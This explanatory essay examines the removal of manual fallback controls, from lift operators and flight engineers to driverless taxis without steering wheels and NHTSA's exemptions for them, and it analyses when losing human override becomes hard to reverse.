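# Removing manual fallback controls and the irreversibility of giving up human override

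## What is a manual fallback, and what does it take for one to work?

A manual fallback is a way for people to do a job themselves when the automated system that normally does it cannot or should not. An airline crew that can fly without the autopilot has one, and so does a county that can count its ballots by hand. Fallbacks cost money and mostly sit idle, and over the past few decades carmakers, election officials and stock exchanges have all given some up. Some of those decisions were sensible, but in other cases the people responsible later wanted to restore the fallback and found it slow or expensive to do so. Companies and governments now face similar decisions about which tasks to hand over to advanced AI and whether to keep the ability to take them back.

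Suppose two driverless taxis have stalled in a road junction. One is a Waymo Jaguar I-PACE, which still has its steering wheel and pedals. Under Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), a police officer can call the company, identify themselves and ask staff to authorise manual mode. Once staff do so, the officer can drive the car away. The other is a Zoox, which has no steering wheel. Under Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), only Zoox staff, remote or on the scene, can switch off autonomous mode, and if the car cannot move under its own power, someone has to tow it. That means chocking the wheels, strapping the control arms, putting skates under all four tyres and winching 2,650 kilograms onto a flatbed. If no Zoox crew is there, responders may move the car with push bumpers, but they risk damaging its sensors.

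A car without a steering wheel can still be moved in limited ways. Tesla normally builds its two-seat Cybercab without a wheel or pedals, and the *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) says responders can push one a very short distance if it still has low-voltage power. Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla’s Cybercabs* adds that Tesla staff can move the car remotely, and that in some situations a working Cybercab also responds to controls on board. But nobody can get in and drive it across town. US regulators approved some robotaxis of this kind in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

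### Stopping, correcting and doing the job

A person overrides an automated system by stopping, correcting or replacing what it is doing. These are three separate powers, and a promise that people can always override a machine may cover only one of them.

A manual fallback lets people do a job without the machine that normally does it, which is the only way to get the job done when the machine is dead. Being able to stop or correct the machine is not enough. Neither the Waymo car nor the Cybercab will drive itself with a door open, and the Cybercab also parks if a passenger unbuckles, but a car stopped in a junction is still in the junction. A pilot can correct an autopilot by dialing in a new heading, but the autopilot is still flying the plane, so this works only as long as the autopilot does.

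Some designers use separate hardware for stopping a car and for driving it manually. Motional, which runs robotaxis based on the Ioniq 5, tells responders that they cannot move the steering wheel or either pedal in driverless mode. The red emergency stop button halts the car, but to drive it, responders must pull up the button and then use a key to switch to manual mode.

Stopping an automated system is enough only if standing still is safe. The International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) defines a component as fail-safe if a given failure leads directly to a safe condition, and adds that the term is meaningful only for a stated kind of failure in a stated situation. A robotaxi that brakes to a halt when a sensor fails is fail-safe with respect to hitting a pedestrian, but the same halt on a railway crossing is a hazard. Many jobs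 have no safe standstill. Halting a vote count leaves an election without a winner, and halting a ventilator may kill the patient. In such cases a stop button is of little use without a fallback, because whoever presses it loses the service and knows that beforehand.

### The five parts of override capacity

Override capacity consists of the controls, skilled people, information, time and authority that an override needs to work. If any one of these is missing, the override fails.

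The officer in the earlier example might find the Waymo car blocking the doors of a fire station. The car has manual controls, but the gear selector and parking brake work only in manual mode, and both need the car's ordinary 12-volt battery. If that battery is flat, the officer may have permission to drive the car but be unable to shift it out of Park.

Waymo's staff have the authority to disengage autonomous mode. The start-stop button will not turn the car off while that mode is on, and the "disengage" buttons on the steering wheel only open a call to the company. If the call fails, an officer cannot take over the driving, even with a steering wheel and a driving licence. In an emergency when nobody can reach the company, Waymo advises moving the car by whatever means are appropriate and expecting damage to the sensors. Staff also need a licence plate or a location from anyone who rings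 the hotline, and the officer needs to know whether the car has left autonomous mode, which they can check by trying to change gear.

A manual fallback needs someone with the skill to use it. This is easy to overlook because nearly every police officer can drive, but it would be more obvious in a city where few people had learned. The fallback also has to work quickly enough. A phone call, an identity check and an authorisation might all go smoothly and still take four minutes, which is too long when a fire engine is waiting to leave the station.

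Motional instead lets responders use the key themselves if its staff are unavailable in an emergency, so the override no longer depends on a phone call. The drawback is that anyone who has the key can drive the car.

Because all five parts have to be present at once, override capacity can be much weaker than any single part suggests. If each part is available on 95 per cent of occasions, independently of the others, all five are available together on about 77 per cent (0.95⁵). Real failures tend to happen together, which makes the average somewhat better than this but concentrates the failures in the storms and blackouts when the automation is also most likely to fail. Improving a part that already works does little if another part is missing, so a better steering wheel does not help an officer who is still on hold.

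The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) turned most of these parts into design rules in its 2003 human factors standard. The standard's chapter *Automation* says that an automated system should allow manual override and should keep its users informed of what it is doing and will do next. The rule on skill is stricter, using "shall" instead of "should". Systems shall not depend so heavily on automation, or on human skills that automation has worn down, that people can no longer recover from an emergency or operate manually. Users should also get backup training in any task that the automation has replaced. Designers shall keep the user in command.

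According to the FAA, automation should not be able to veto a user's actions unless the user has too little time to decide. That exception was reasonable, but it is broad, because it will routinely apply to machines that work faster than people can follow.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have long used a scale for how much of a task a machine has taken over. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced it while reviewing how people control undersea vehicles from a distance. The FAA gives a later version with ten steps, here numbered from the bottom:

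| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it judges this necessary |
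| 10 | Acts autonomously, with no human intervention |

Up to level 4 a person still carries out the action, and so regularly practises at least some of the skill. At level 6 the machine acts unless someone objects. From level 7 upwards people find out afterwards, if at all. A trading program that places orders and then reports them is at level 7, and so is a machine that tallies votes and prints the total. A robotaxi on an ordinary trip is at or near the top.

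Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale in 2000 by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a high level of automation at one stage and a low level at another. For example, vote-counting machines read and add up ballots with almost no human help, while officials still decide whether to certify the result.

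The FAA also advised that, for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action, which is level 4 on the scale. If driving in city traffic counts as such a task, robotaxis are about six levels above what the agency recommended for its own systems in 2003.

The scale describes what a machine does in normal operation, so it doesn't show whether people have a fallback if the machine fails. A robotaxi with a steering wheel and one without are at the same level because both do all of the driving. A paperless voting machine, which stores votes only in electronic memory, can share a level with a scanner that reads paper ballots, although officials can recount only the paper by hand. Jamieson and Skraaning criticize such scales more broadly, doubting that levels of automation predict much or help in designing highly automated systems. Their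 criticism is a good reason not to infer from a level how well people will cope when the machine fails, but a level is still a convenient shorthand for how much of the work the machine does.

### Removal, decay and degrees of irreversibility

People lose fallbacks through deliberate removal or through disuse. When a carmaker leaves out the steering wheel or an exchange closes its trading floor, the decision has a date and usually a stated reason that others can examine. Decay through disuse happens without anyone deciding on it. The controls stay in place, but the people who knew how to use them retire or get out of practice, the instructions go out of date, and the manager who could have given permission moves to another job. The FAA warned that less active involvement can slow people's responses in an emergency and, in the long term, erode their knowledge and skill. How fast that happens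 varies with the skill.

Decay is harder to notice than removal because the fallback still exists on paper, and only a drill or a real failure will show that it no longer works. Decay also makes removal more likely. After some years of disuse, the manual controls look like clutter. Taking them out seems harmless because hardly anyone could have used them anyway, but it also means that nobody can practise with them again.

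With enough money and time, people can usually reverse either kind of loss, for example by putting back a steering wheel or retraining a team of clerks. So it makes more sense to treat irreversibility as a matter of degree, measured by how much rebuilding would cost and how long it would take compared with how long people can wait.

The comparison uses two terms. Rebuild time is how long it takes to restore a working manual fallback once it has been dropped. The grace period is how long a service can be down before serious harm begins. "Grace period" comes from nuclear safety, where the IAEA defined it more narrowly as how long a safety function holds after an accident without any action by staff. Business continuity planners use a closer equivalent, the "maximum tolerable period of disruption". Mid Sussex District Council's *Business Continuity Policy Appendix A* follows the international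 standard ISO 22301 in defining this as the time it would take for the harm from not providing a service to become unacceptable.

The IAEA pointed out that nobody can calculate a grace period for a nuclear plant without first specifying which accidents count and how much radiation is allowable. The grace period for any other service also depends on how "serious harm" is defined. A town might manage without card payments for an hour if the harm is lost sales, or for a week if it is people going without food.

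*Recovery Time Objective (RTO)*, an entry in the online glossary BCMpedia, quotes a rule from the 2012 edition of the same standard: the target time for restoring a service must be shorter than the time it takes for the harm to become unacceptable. Planners generally apply this rule to existing backups, but it also applies to fallbacks that would have to be rebuilt. Let *R* be the rebuild time and *G* the grace period. An organisation can drop its fallback and rebuild it in time after the automation fails only if *R* < *G*. Otherwise, the fallback has to be in place before the failure. With notice *W* of the failure, the condition becomes *R* < *W* + *G*, as long as people start rebuilding when the warning comes.

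A hypothetical payroll office that could return to paying staff by hand within five days, and whose staff could wait fourteen, can let its manual process lapse. A hypothetical hospital pharmacy would need ninety days to restore manual dispensing, but its patients could wait only six hours. Its rebuild time is 360 times its grace period. No likely amount of warning would close that gap, so the pharmacy has to maintain its manual fallback or accept the harm when the machine fails.

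Estimates of *R* tend to be too low if they cover only the equipment. All five parts of override capacity have to be restored, and some can't be restored until others are. Tesla keeps some Cybercabs with manual controls for testing, and these show roughly what the hardware alone involves: a steer-by-wire wheel, electronic pedals, an airbag moved into the wheel, extra cabling and a support structure for the steering column. Drivers can't start practising with such controls until they are fitted, so training time adds to refitting time. If restoring authority requires a change in the law, that may take longer than both.

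Cost can keep a firm from restoring its manual fallback even when the work would be quick. If a firm could restore its fallback in a week, but only by spending more than the automation ever saved, it will probably put the decision off, and its people will get a little more out of practice each year it waits.

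## Why are manual controls removed, and when is that the right choice?

Owners often remove a manual fallback to save money. According to Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, J. G. Morgan of Otis, a lift manufacturer, calculated for building managers in 1927 that two lifts running round the clock needed four operators, whose wages came to about $4,000 a year. Suppose automatic lifts in the same building would have stuck twice a year, and an operator on board could have prevented $200 of harm to the tenants each time. The owner would then have been paying operators $4,000 a year to prevent $400 of harm.

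The same comparison works for any fallback. Let *c* be the yearly cost of keeping it, *q* the number of times a year it rescues the service, and *L* the harm it prevents each time. People also use manual controls when they shouldn't, so let *m* be the number of mistaken uses a year and *H* the harm each one does. The fallback is worth keeping if *qL* > *c* + *mH*.

Defenders of manual control tend to forget that human operators can cause accidents too. Lift operators used to level the car with the floor by hand, and sometimes misjudged it. The lift historian Lee Gray explains in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015) that passengers who jumped for a departing car could trip and end up half in and half out, with no time for the operator to stop. The engineer Charles Lerch argued in a 1953 patent application that automatic lifts were "substantially safer" because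 their doors and levelling no longer depended on human judgement. Lerch was trying to sell equipment for such lifts (Elevator World, *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*), but his reasoning was sound.

Better automation strengthens the argument that override is itself a hazard. For example, a system might fail on one occasion in 10,000, and its supervisor might catch 90% of failures but also step in wrongly on 1% of the occasions when the system is working properly. Over 10,000 occasions, the supervisor would make an average of 0.9 correct overrides and about 100 mistaken ones. People would be safer without the control unless a correct override prevented more than 111 times the harm that a mistaken one caused. If engineers made the system ten times more reliable and the supervisor stayed the same, that threshold would rise to about 1,100 times.

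Those ratios make manual controls look worse than they are. A passenger who stops a lift for no reason wastes a minute of other people's time, while one who stops it on the way to a burning floor may save several lives. Designers can also make it harder to use a control by mistake. If a locked cover cut the supervisor's wrong interventions from one in 100 to one in 10,000 without slowing the right ones, there would be roughly one mistaken override for each correct one, and most of the case for removing the control would be gone.

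Some designs leave no room for human control. Engineers made the F-16 fighter unstable in pitch so that it would manoeuvre better, and no pilot could make the continual small corrections it needs, so computers make them. Many jet engines have a full-authority digital controller, which sets every operating parameter and has no manual bypass. In a more modest example, Nichols's *The Evolution of Elevators* describes modern office lifts in which riders enter their floor on the landing, so that software can put people with similar destinations in the same car. If riders could choose a different floor once inside, they would undo some of that sorting. In these cases, giving up control makes the machine better, and adding a fallback would require a different design.

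Competition can force a firm to drop a fallback it would rather keep. An airline that pays three people to fly a jet has higher costs than a rival that pays two, and passengers rarely choose a flight by the size of its crew. If the third person adds little, travellers benefit, because competition passes the saving on to them. But the same pressure also removes fallbacks that are worth their cost, if the failures they guard against are rare or mostly hurt people outside the firm. A rival's decision to drop a fallback therefore explains why others follow, but it doesn't show that any of them were right. A rule that binds every firm removes the pressure, and aviation has such rules. In the European Union, the largest aeroplane that a single pilot may fly at night or on instruments is a turboprop with nine passenger seats, according to a rulemaking document from the European Union Aviation Safety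 Agency (EASA).

### How lifts lost their operators

Manufacturers had an automatic lift by 1900, but according to Henn, nervous passengers walked in, saw no operator and walked out again. Gray explains that early automatic lifts were also no use in busy buildings, because riders had to open and close the doors themselves and the car answered only one call at a time. Otis engineers largely solved the traffic problem in 1925 with a system that remembered calls and collected everyone going the same way. The company advertised its push-button lifts as "safer and surer than human hands and heads". Nichols, who works for Otis, dates the first operatorless lift to 1950, in a Dallas office building. The 1900 and 1950 dates differ partly because the term can cover both a slow push-button lift in a private house and an automatic bank of lifts in an office tower.

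Building owners could also use partly automatic lifts during those decades. Some lifts had a switch that let an operator drive at rush hour and let the car run automatically when traffic was light. Another of Otis's 1925 designs kept the operator but reduced the job to pressing floor buttons, working the doors and starting the car. According to an earlier instalment of Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, its control panel had a safety switch to stop the car and, behind a glass cover, a second switch that let the car run with its doors open in emergencies such as fires.

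A strike in 1945 then showed how much New York's commercial buildings depended on their lift operators. On 24 September about 15,000 lift operators, doormen, porters and maintenance workers walked out. *Working Class New York* (Freeman, 2021) reports that more than 1.5 million people were idle for a week, at an estimated cost to the economy of $100 million. Some of them, including a quarter of a million members of the garment unions, stayed out to respect the picket lines. The strike hit at least 1,575 office buildings, according to *Liftmen Strike* (1945) in New Zealand's Timaru Herald. People could still use the stairs, but few would climb dozens of flights to reach their desks. An arbitrator eventually gave the strikers favourable terms.

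Henn says building owners responded by demanding a change. The strike must have made automatic lifts more attractive by adding the risk of a shutdown to the yearly wage bill, but it can't be the whole explanation. Morgan was already making the wage argument eighteen years earlier, and New York still had 35,000 lift operators in 1950. According to their union, the number had dropped to 10,000 by 1963.

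Manufacturers spent the years in between persuading the public to use automatic lifts. In 1954 Westinghouse fitted a lift in a new Manhattan office building with a recorded voice that asked riders to press a button. The lift also had a red emergency stop button, an alarm bell and, by one account, a speaker through which riders could talk to an engineer. The New Yorker, as quoted in Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, reported that owners were putting operators in lifts designed to run without them, and would keep them there until tenants were brave enough to press the buttons themselves. So for a time many buildings paid for both automatic lifts and operators, which was expensive but gave owners and riders a long time to observe the automation while someone in the car could still take over.

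The operators' trade then almost disappeared. The economist James Bessen found that lift operator was the only one of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census that automation had since eliminated, according to the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017).

### What replaced the operator

Passengers later lost the stop button too. The 1987 edition of the US lift safety code, written by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), took the stop switch out of public reach. Fire Engineering's *Operating Elevator Cars During a Building Fire* reports that the lift industry objected to a public switch mainly because criminals could misuse it. An attacker could use it to trap someone between floors, which is an example of the *mH* term. The button had once reassured nervous riders, but few still needed that reassurance by 1987.

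But the change also took the switch away from firefighters, and years later many of them still hadn't noticed it was gone. Firefighters asked for it back, and the 2004 edition of the code put a stop switch behind a locked cover with the other firefighter controls. The 2006 edition required a common key for new lifts so that crews wouldn't need a different key for each one.

Firefighters need these controls because an automatic lift keeps answering calls during a fire and may carry people to the burning floor. *Status of the Use of Elevators in Fires*, from the Society of Fire Protection Engineers, describes how the controls work. A smoke detector in a lift lobby or machine room, or a firefighter with a key, recalls the cars and takes them out of normal service. A firefighter can then use a key inside a car to drive it manually. In that mode the car does not respond to calls from the landings,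 and the light beams that normally hold the doors open are switched off. By 2007, ASME (2007) required this equipment on nearly all automatic lifts.

After lift operators left, engineers had to work out which of the operators' abilities still mattered and build those back in. Detailed rules for firefighters' controls entered the main body of the lift code only in 1973, when most of New York's operators had already gone. The first official guide to getting people out of stalled lifts came out the same year, though building owners had been asking for one since the 1960s, according to ASME's *Guide for Emergency Personnel* (2015). Some buildings from before the 1970s may still have no firefighters' controls.

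The outcome was still good. Passengers gave up control of the car but kept an alarm and a way to call for help. Trained people got a narrower override with its own key, instructions and warning light. This works because people in a stalled lift can usually wait safely for a rescuer, since the car hangs from its ropes with the brakes on.

### Limits on what a pilot can command

An airliner can't stop in mid-air while someone fetches a key to unlock manual control, so its designers have to decide in advance whether the pilot can override the computer. Flight-envelope protection is software that keeps an aircraft within the speeds, angles and loads it can withstand. When the pilot moves a control, a computer checks the input against sensor readings of speed, attitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), then moves the control surfaces only as far as the limits allow.

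Airbus has made most of these limits hard since the A320 entered service in 1988, meaning that pilots can't override them in normal flight. A pilot who pulls the sidestick all the way back gets the steepest climb the computer's safety limits allow. This is useful when a mountain appears ahead, because the pilot doesn't have to judge how close the aircraft is to stalling. Computer or sensor failures remove the limits in stages, and crews can do the same deliberately by switching off certain units. Boeing chose soft limits for its 777. The controls get heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who keeps pulling can go past it.

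The crash of American Airlines Flight 587 in November 2001 supports the case for hard limits. The aircraft, an Airbus A300-600, was an older design without full envelope protection. It limited how far the rudder could move at higher speeds, but it didn't prevent a pilot from swinging the rudder repeatedly from side to side. The first officer did this after the jet met turbulence from another aircraft, and the loads tore off the tail fin. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died. US investigators blamed the first officer's unnecessary and excessive use of the rudder, and said the airline's training and the sensitivity of the pedals had contributed.

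Qantas Flight 72 is evidence against hard limits, which pilots cannot override. In October 2008, one of the three units supplying flight data to an Airbus A330 began sending false readings of the angle of attack. The flight computers responded as if the aircraft were close to stalling and pushed the nose down twice, throwing people against the ceiling and injuring more than a hundred. The captain pulled back on the sidestick and reported that it seemed to have no effect at first. A soft limit would have let him oppose the false command by pulling harder, although the command was so brief that he might not have managed it.

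One accident on each side isn't enough to show which approach is safer. The comparison would also need to include flights on which a limit prevented a crash, and those rarely make the news. The accidents do show what each approach relies on. A hard limit depends on accurate sensor data, so it needs independent sensors and a reliable way to reject a faulty one. A soft limit works only if pilots don't push through it in a panic, when they can push very hard.

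### From three crew to two, and perhaps one

Large jets used to carry a flight engineer, who sat at a side panel and managed the engines, fuel, electricity, hydraulics and cabin pressure. Automatic systems took over most of this work from the late 1970s, and new displays showed the two pilots any faults and the steps for handling them. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two people could safely fly the new generation of jets. Airlines kept flight engineers on older jets until those jets were retired.

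After the engineer's job was removed, the two pilots could still operate most of those systems by hand, but the crew had less spare capacity in a bad emergency. When an engine on a Qantas A380 blew apart in 2010, the crew needed about 50 minutes to work through the fault messages, even with five pilots in the cockpit. Still, two-person crews have flown most of the world's airline traffic for decades, and flying became much safer during that time. Better engines, training and air traffic control contributed to this, so the record doesn't prove that the engineer added nothing, but it does make it hard to argue that removing the job was a mistake.

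Manufacturers now want to go further. EASA studied two proposals, one for a single pilot to fly during the cruise while the other rests, and one for a single pilot to fly the whole way. In June 2025 the agency concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that either would be at least as safe as flying with two pilots, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that before the agency looks at the cruise proposal again, it wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats.

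The pilots' unions had opposed the idea from the start. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) argued that resting one pilot during cruise was a way to extend the maximum hours that crews may fly. Pilots and manufacturers both have a financial interest in the outcome, but the safety objection holds regardless of motive. Two pilots in the cockpit can override each other, but one who is asleep outside it might need several minutes to wake up and understand the situation. That pilot is still a fallback, but the grace period might be only a few seconds.

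The United States has recently reversed a smaller cut in crew numbers. For 40 years the FAA had let trained pilots fly some older Cessna Citation business jets alone, although the jets' certificates called for two pilots. The exemption covered about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The FAA ended it on 29 September 2026. It had reviewed 14 organisations that held exemptions, and withdrew or refused to extend the exemptions of 13 (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*). The review had found improper training and incomplete or falsified records.

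The FAA also found that the exempted jets had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as Citation models approved for one pilot. It counted aircraft instead of flight hours, so the difference would disappear if the exempted jets flew twice as much. Industry groups have asked for the underlying data. Both groups were flying with one pilot, so the figure doesn't show that two pilots are safer than one. If it is accurate, it suggests that taking a person out of a machine designed for two is riskier than designing the machine for one, although the older jets' age and the poor training may account for some of the gap.

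### Conditions for removing a fallback

These cases support five conditions for taking out a manual control or the person who works it:

1. The automation has already done the whole job at least as safely as people, in the conditions it will face.
2. When it fails, it comes to rest somewhere safe, or people have another way to do the job within the grace period.
3. The fallback costs more, in money and in mistaken use, than the harm it averts, including harm to people outside the firm.
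4. Trained people keep a narrower override for foreseeable emergencies that the automation handles badly.
5. Designers built the equipment to work without the missing person, and someone independent keeps checking that any conditions attached to the removal still hold.

Lifts in ordinary service met the first three conditions by the time the operators left, but did not meet the fourth until firefighters got their controls. The 1987 decision to remove the stop switch was right for passengers and wrong for firefighters, for the same reason. Jets without a flight engineer meet all five conditions, and the two pilots provide the narrower override.

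Going by EASA's evidence, an airliner with one pilot at the controls fails the first condition. It probably fails the second as well, because if the only pilot awake collapses, the aircraft can't wait for help. The old Citations failed the fifth. They were designed for two pilots, and flying with one was acceptable because of a training programme, but the FAA said some of the people running that programme had stopped carrying it out properly. Because the aircraft still had the second seat, the FAA could restore the old rule with a notice, and owners only had to find a qualified person to sit there.

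## What happened when cars lost their steering wheels?

Google began by building cars whose drivers would take over when needed. In 2012 and 2013 it lent prototypes to employees, who could let the software drive on motorways as long as they kept watching the road. They promised to watch, and they knew that cameras in the car would film them. Some napped, put on make-up or played with their phones, and one turned round at 65 miles an hour to look for a phone charger in the back. Google's engineers decided that better software would only make people pay less attention. The engineers also saw that people who have stopped watching can't take over in a second or two, because they don't know what is happening around the car.

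In May 2014 Google showed a two-seater with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. Passengers had one button to start and another to stop, and software limited the car to 25 miles an hour. California allowed road tests only with someone on board who could take control, so Google fitted a temporary wheel and pedals for those tests. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a car without a wheel or pedals. The project became Waymo in 2016 and a year later retired the two-seaters in favor of converted Chrysler minivans, which could drive at normal speeds. The minivans had steering wheels because Chrysler built them for human drivers, and Waymo's Jaguars have them for the same reason.

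A steering wheel in a driverless car can let someone inside take over while the car is moving, or let someone get into a stopped car and drive it away. Google's volunteers showed how bad people are at taking over a moving car. Nobody tested them on driving a stopped car away, which is much easier because the person arrives alert and the car stays put until they press a pedal. A good case for dropping the takeover driver is therefore not enough to justify removing the wheel.

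### From temporary permission to permanent rule

US regulators don't approve car designs in advance. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). Most of those standards assume a driver. Under the brake standard, for example, "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control" (quoted in Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*).

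Google asked NHTSA how such rules applied to its two-seater. In February 2016 the agency replied that it would treat the software as the driver wherever a standard mentioned a driver. But the brake standard required a foot-operated control, so Google would still need either an exemption or a change to the standard.

NHTSA changed the crash-protection standards first. Its *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) describes a March 2022 rule that revised definitions for cars without manual controls and exempted vehicles that carry no people, such as delivery robots, from occupant-protection requirements. The rule also defined manual driving controls as those an occupant can use for sustained, real-time steering, braking or acceleration. It dealt with how well a car protects people in a crash, and the brake standard still required a pedal, although some headlines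 at the time announced that cars no longer needed human controls.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, tried to do without an exemption. It certified its own car in 2022, and NHTSA opened an audit the next year. In 2025 Zoox asked for permission to run a demonstration and wrote that it expected the permission to resolve the audit completely.

NHTSA (2025) granted the request that August, for one year and with 28 conditions. Zoox could carry members of the public but could not keep any fares. Its cars could go no faster than 25 miles an hour in San Francisco and 45 around Las Vegas, and they had to stay off the roads in heavy rain, thick fog or strong wind. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty at all times, ready to make any car stop or pull over. Zoox could run no more than 50 cars at once until it had reported on a full month of driving and discussed the results with the agency. It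 also had to cover any label with the claim that the cars met all the standards.

Under the letter, NHTSA could change, suspend or revoke the permission at its discretion. Once the permission expired, Zoox had 15 days to prove that it had exported or destroyed each car, or to certify that it would keep the car off public roads. Few of the lift owners or airlines that dropped a human operator had to plan for a reversal in this way.

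A larger permission followed on 31 July 2026. NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* excuses Zoox from parts of eight standards, which cover defrosting, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, glazing and two kinds of crash protection. None is about steering. The agency accepted Zoox's argument that its car is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. Zoox can build up to 2,500 cars a year for two years and charge for rides, once state and local authorities agree. ABC News reports that Amazon eventually hopes to produce 10,000 a year, four times that limit.

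Carrier Management (2026) reports that Zoox can't sell the cars to the public, must keep its remote operators in the United States, and must publish maps of where the cars run. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said the agency could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety problems. General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, had asked for a similar exemption for its Origin shuttle, but InsideEVs notes that Cruise closed without receiving one.

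#### Permissions that widen in steps

NHTSA also changed how it supervises exempt cars. In the past it seldom attached terms to an exemption, and when it did, it fixed them for the life of the vehicle. Fixed terms suit a car with an unusual headlamp, but a driverless car's abilities can change with every software update. Under the new method, described in NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the exemption contains one permanent condition, that the company must obey a separate document called an operational authorisation. The first authorisation comes with the exemption and covers only what the cars can do at that point. When the company wants to do more, it asks for a new one. The agency can also change the terms if safety problems arise.

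This is staged delegation, in which a regulator approves each step. Unlike a single decision, it doesn't require NHTSA to predict in 2026 what Zoox's software will be able to do in 2028. NHTSA can also withdraw permission for one step, such as driving at night or in a new city, without closing the whole service. This matters because a regulator will hesitate to impose a sanction if the only one it has is closure.

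The method depends on what the agency asks for before each step. The agency says in its notice that it will tailor authorisations to each manufacturer, and the notice sets no common threshold, such as a number of miles or a maximum rate of blocked roads. The 2025 letter was more specific, with its limit of 50 cars and its month of data. If thresholds are not fixed beforehand, a company that has already bought cars and hired staff for the next city can put heavy pressure on the people deciding whether it is ready.

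Cars may also outlast the exemption that allowed them. NHTSA's *Zoox* (2026), a request for comments on the application, states that the exemption's terms might apply throughout the vehicles' useful life. If the exemption lapses in 2028, Zoox will have to stop building these cars, but it can probably keep running those it has already built unless NHTSA orders otherwise.

#### What changes when the standard changes

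NHTSA is rewriting its safety standards to accommodate driverless cars without manual controls. In March 2026 it proposed to drop the requirements for a gear display, wipers and a windscreen defroster in these cars, and in April it proposed to adjust the rule on where to put the tyre label, which assumes a driver's side. In June it proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement, though the cars would still have to stop within the same distances, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. Proposals on mirrors, lights, controls and stability systems are to follow. Once these changes are complete, exemptions for individual vehicles "may no longer be necessary", according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

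The agency would then have moved from a permission that runs out to a rule that doesn't:

| | Demonstration exemption, 2025 | Commercial exemption, 2026 | Amended standards, proposed 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars covered | Listed Zoox cars | Up to 2,500 new Zoox cars a year | Any maker's cars without manual controls |
| Sale to the public | No | No | Yes |
| End date | 4 August 2026 | 31 July 2028 | None |
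| To reverse it | Agency revokes it | Agency revokes it | Agency makes a new rule |

NHTSA first asked the public about regulatory barriers to driverless cars in February 2018, and it took more than eight years to propose a change to the brake standard. A rule to restore the pedal might go faster after a bad accident, but the agency would still have to publish a proposal, take comments and defend the result in court if a manufacturer sued. US law also lets an agency lift a restriction faster than it can impose one. A new standard normally can't take effect for at least 180 days, but an agency can waive the delay when it is lifting a restriction, and NHTSA wants the gear-display change to apply at once. Restored controls would also come only on newly built cars, and those already on the road would stay as they are unless the agency could show that they were defective.

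States probably couldn't fill the gap with their own rules. When a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, any state standard for that aspect must be identical. A state that required a brake pedal in every taxi for the sake of its fire crews would likely lose in court.

The proposals also give manufacturers a reason to remove controls completely. NHTSA insists that any car with manual driving controls must keep meeting every existing requirement, even if it can drive itself. That is sensible for a car that people will drive at speed, but a manufacturer that kept a simple wheel only for moving a stalled car would also have to pay for wipers, a defroster and everything else a driver needs. A competitor that left the wheel out would avoid those costs. Manufacturers may be able to get around this with a plug-in controller for someone standing beside the car, which probably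 wouldn't count because the legal definition covers controls that an occupant uses.

One argument for the change is that it makes little sense to require a gear display that nobody will look at, or to review the same missing pedal for each company. NHTSA also keeps its power to investigate defects and order recalls, and it has begun work on the first standards for how well automated driving systems must drive. The timing is more worrying, because Morrison expects those standards by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029, whereas the agency hopes to finish removing the requirements for driver's equipment within months. For perhaps two years, a company could sell any number of cars without manual controls, with no federal standard for how well they must drive.

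### Tesla certifies its own car

Tesla took the approach Zoox had tried in 2022 and certified that the Cybercab meets every standard that applies to it. The company began commercial rides in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of cars at about 1,000 and says the agency will examine how much Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply.

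Tesla had a strong commercial reason to avoid an exemption. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to build millions of Cybercabs, and an exemption would have limited production, as Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) points out. The limit is 2,500 cars a year.

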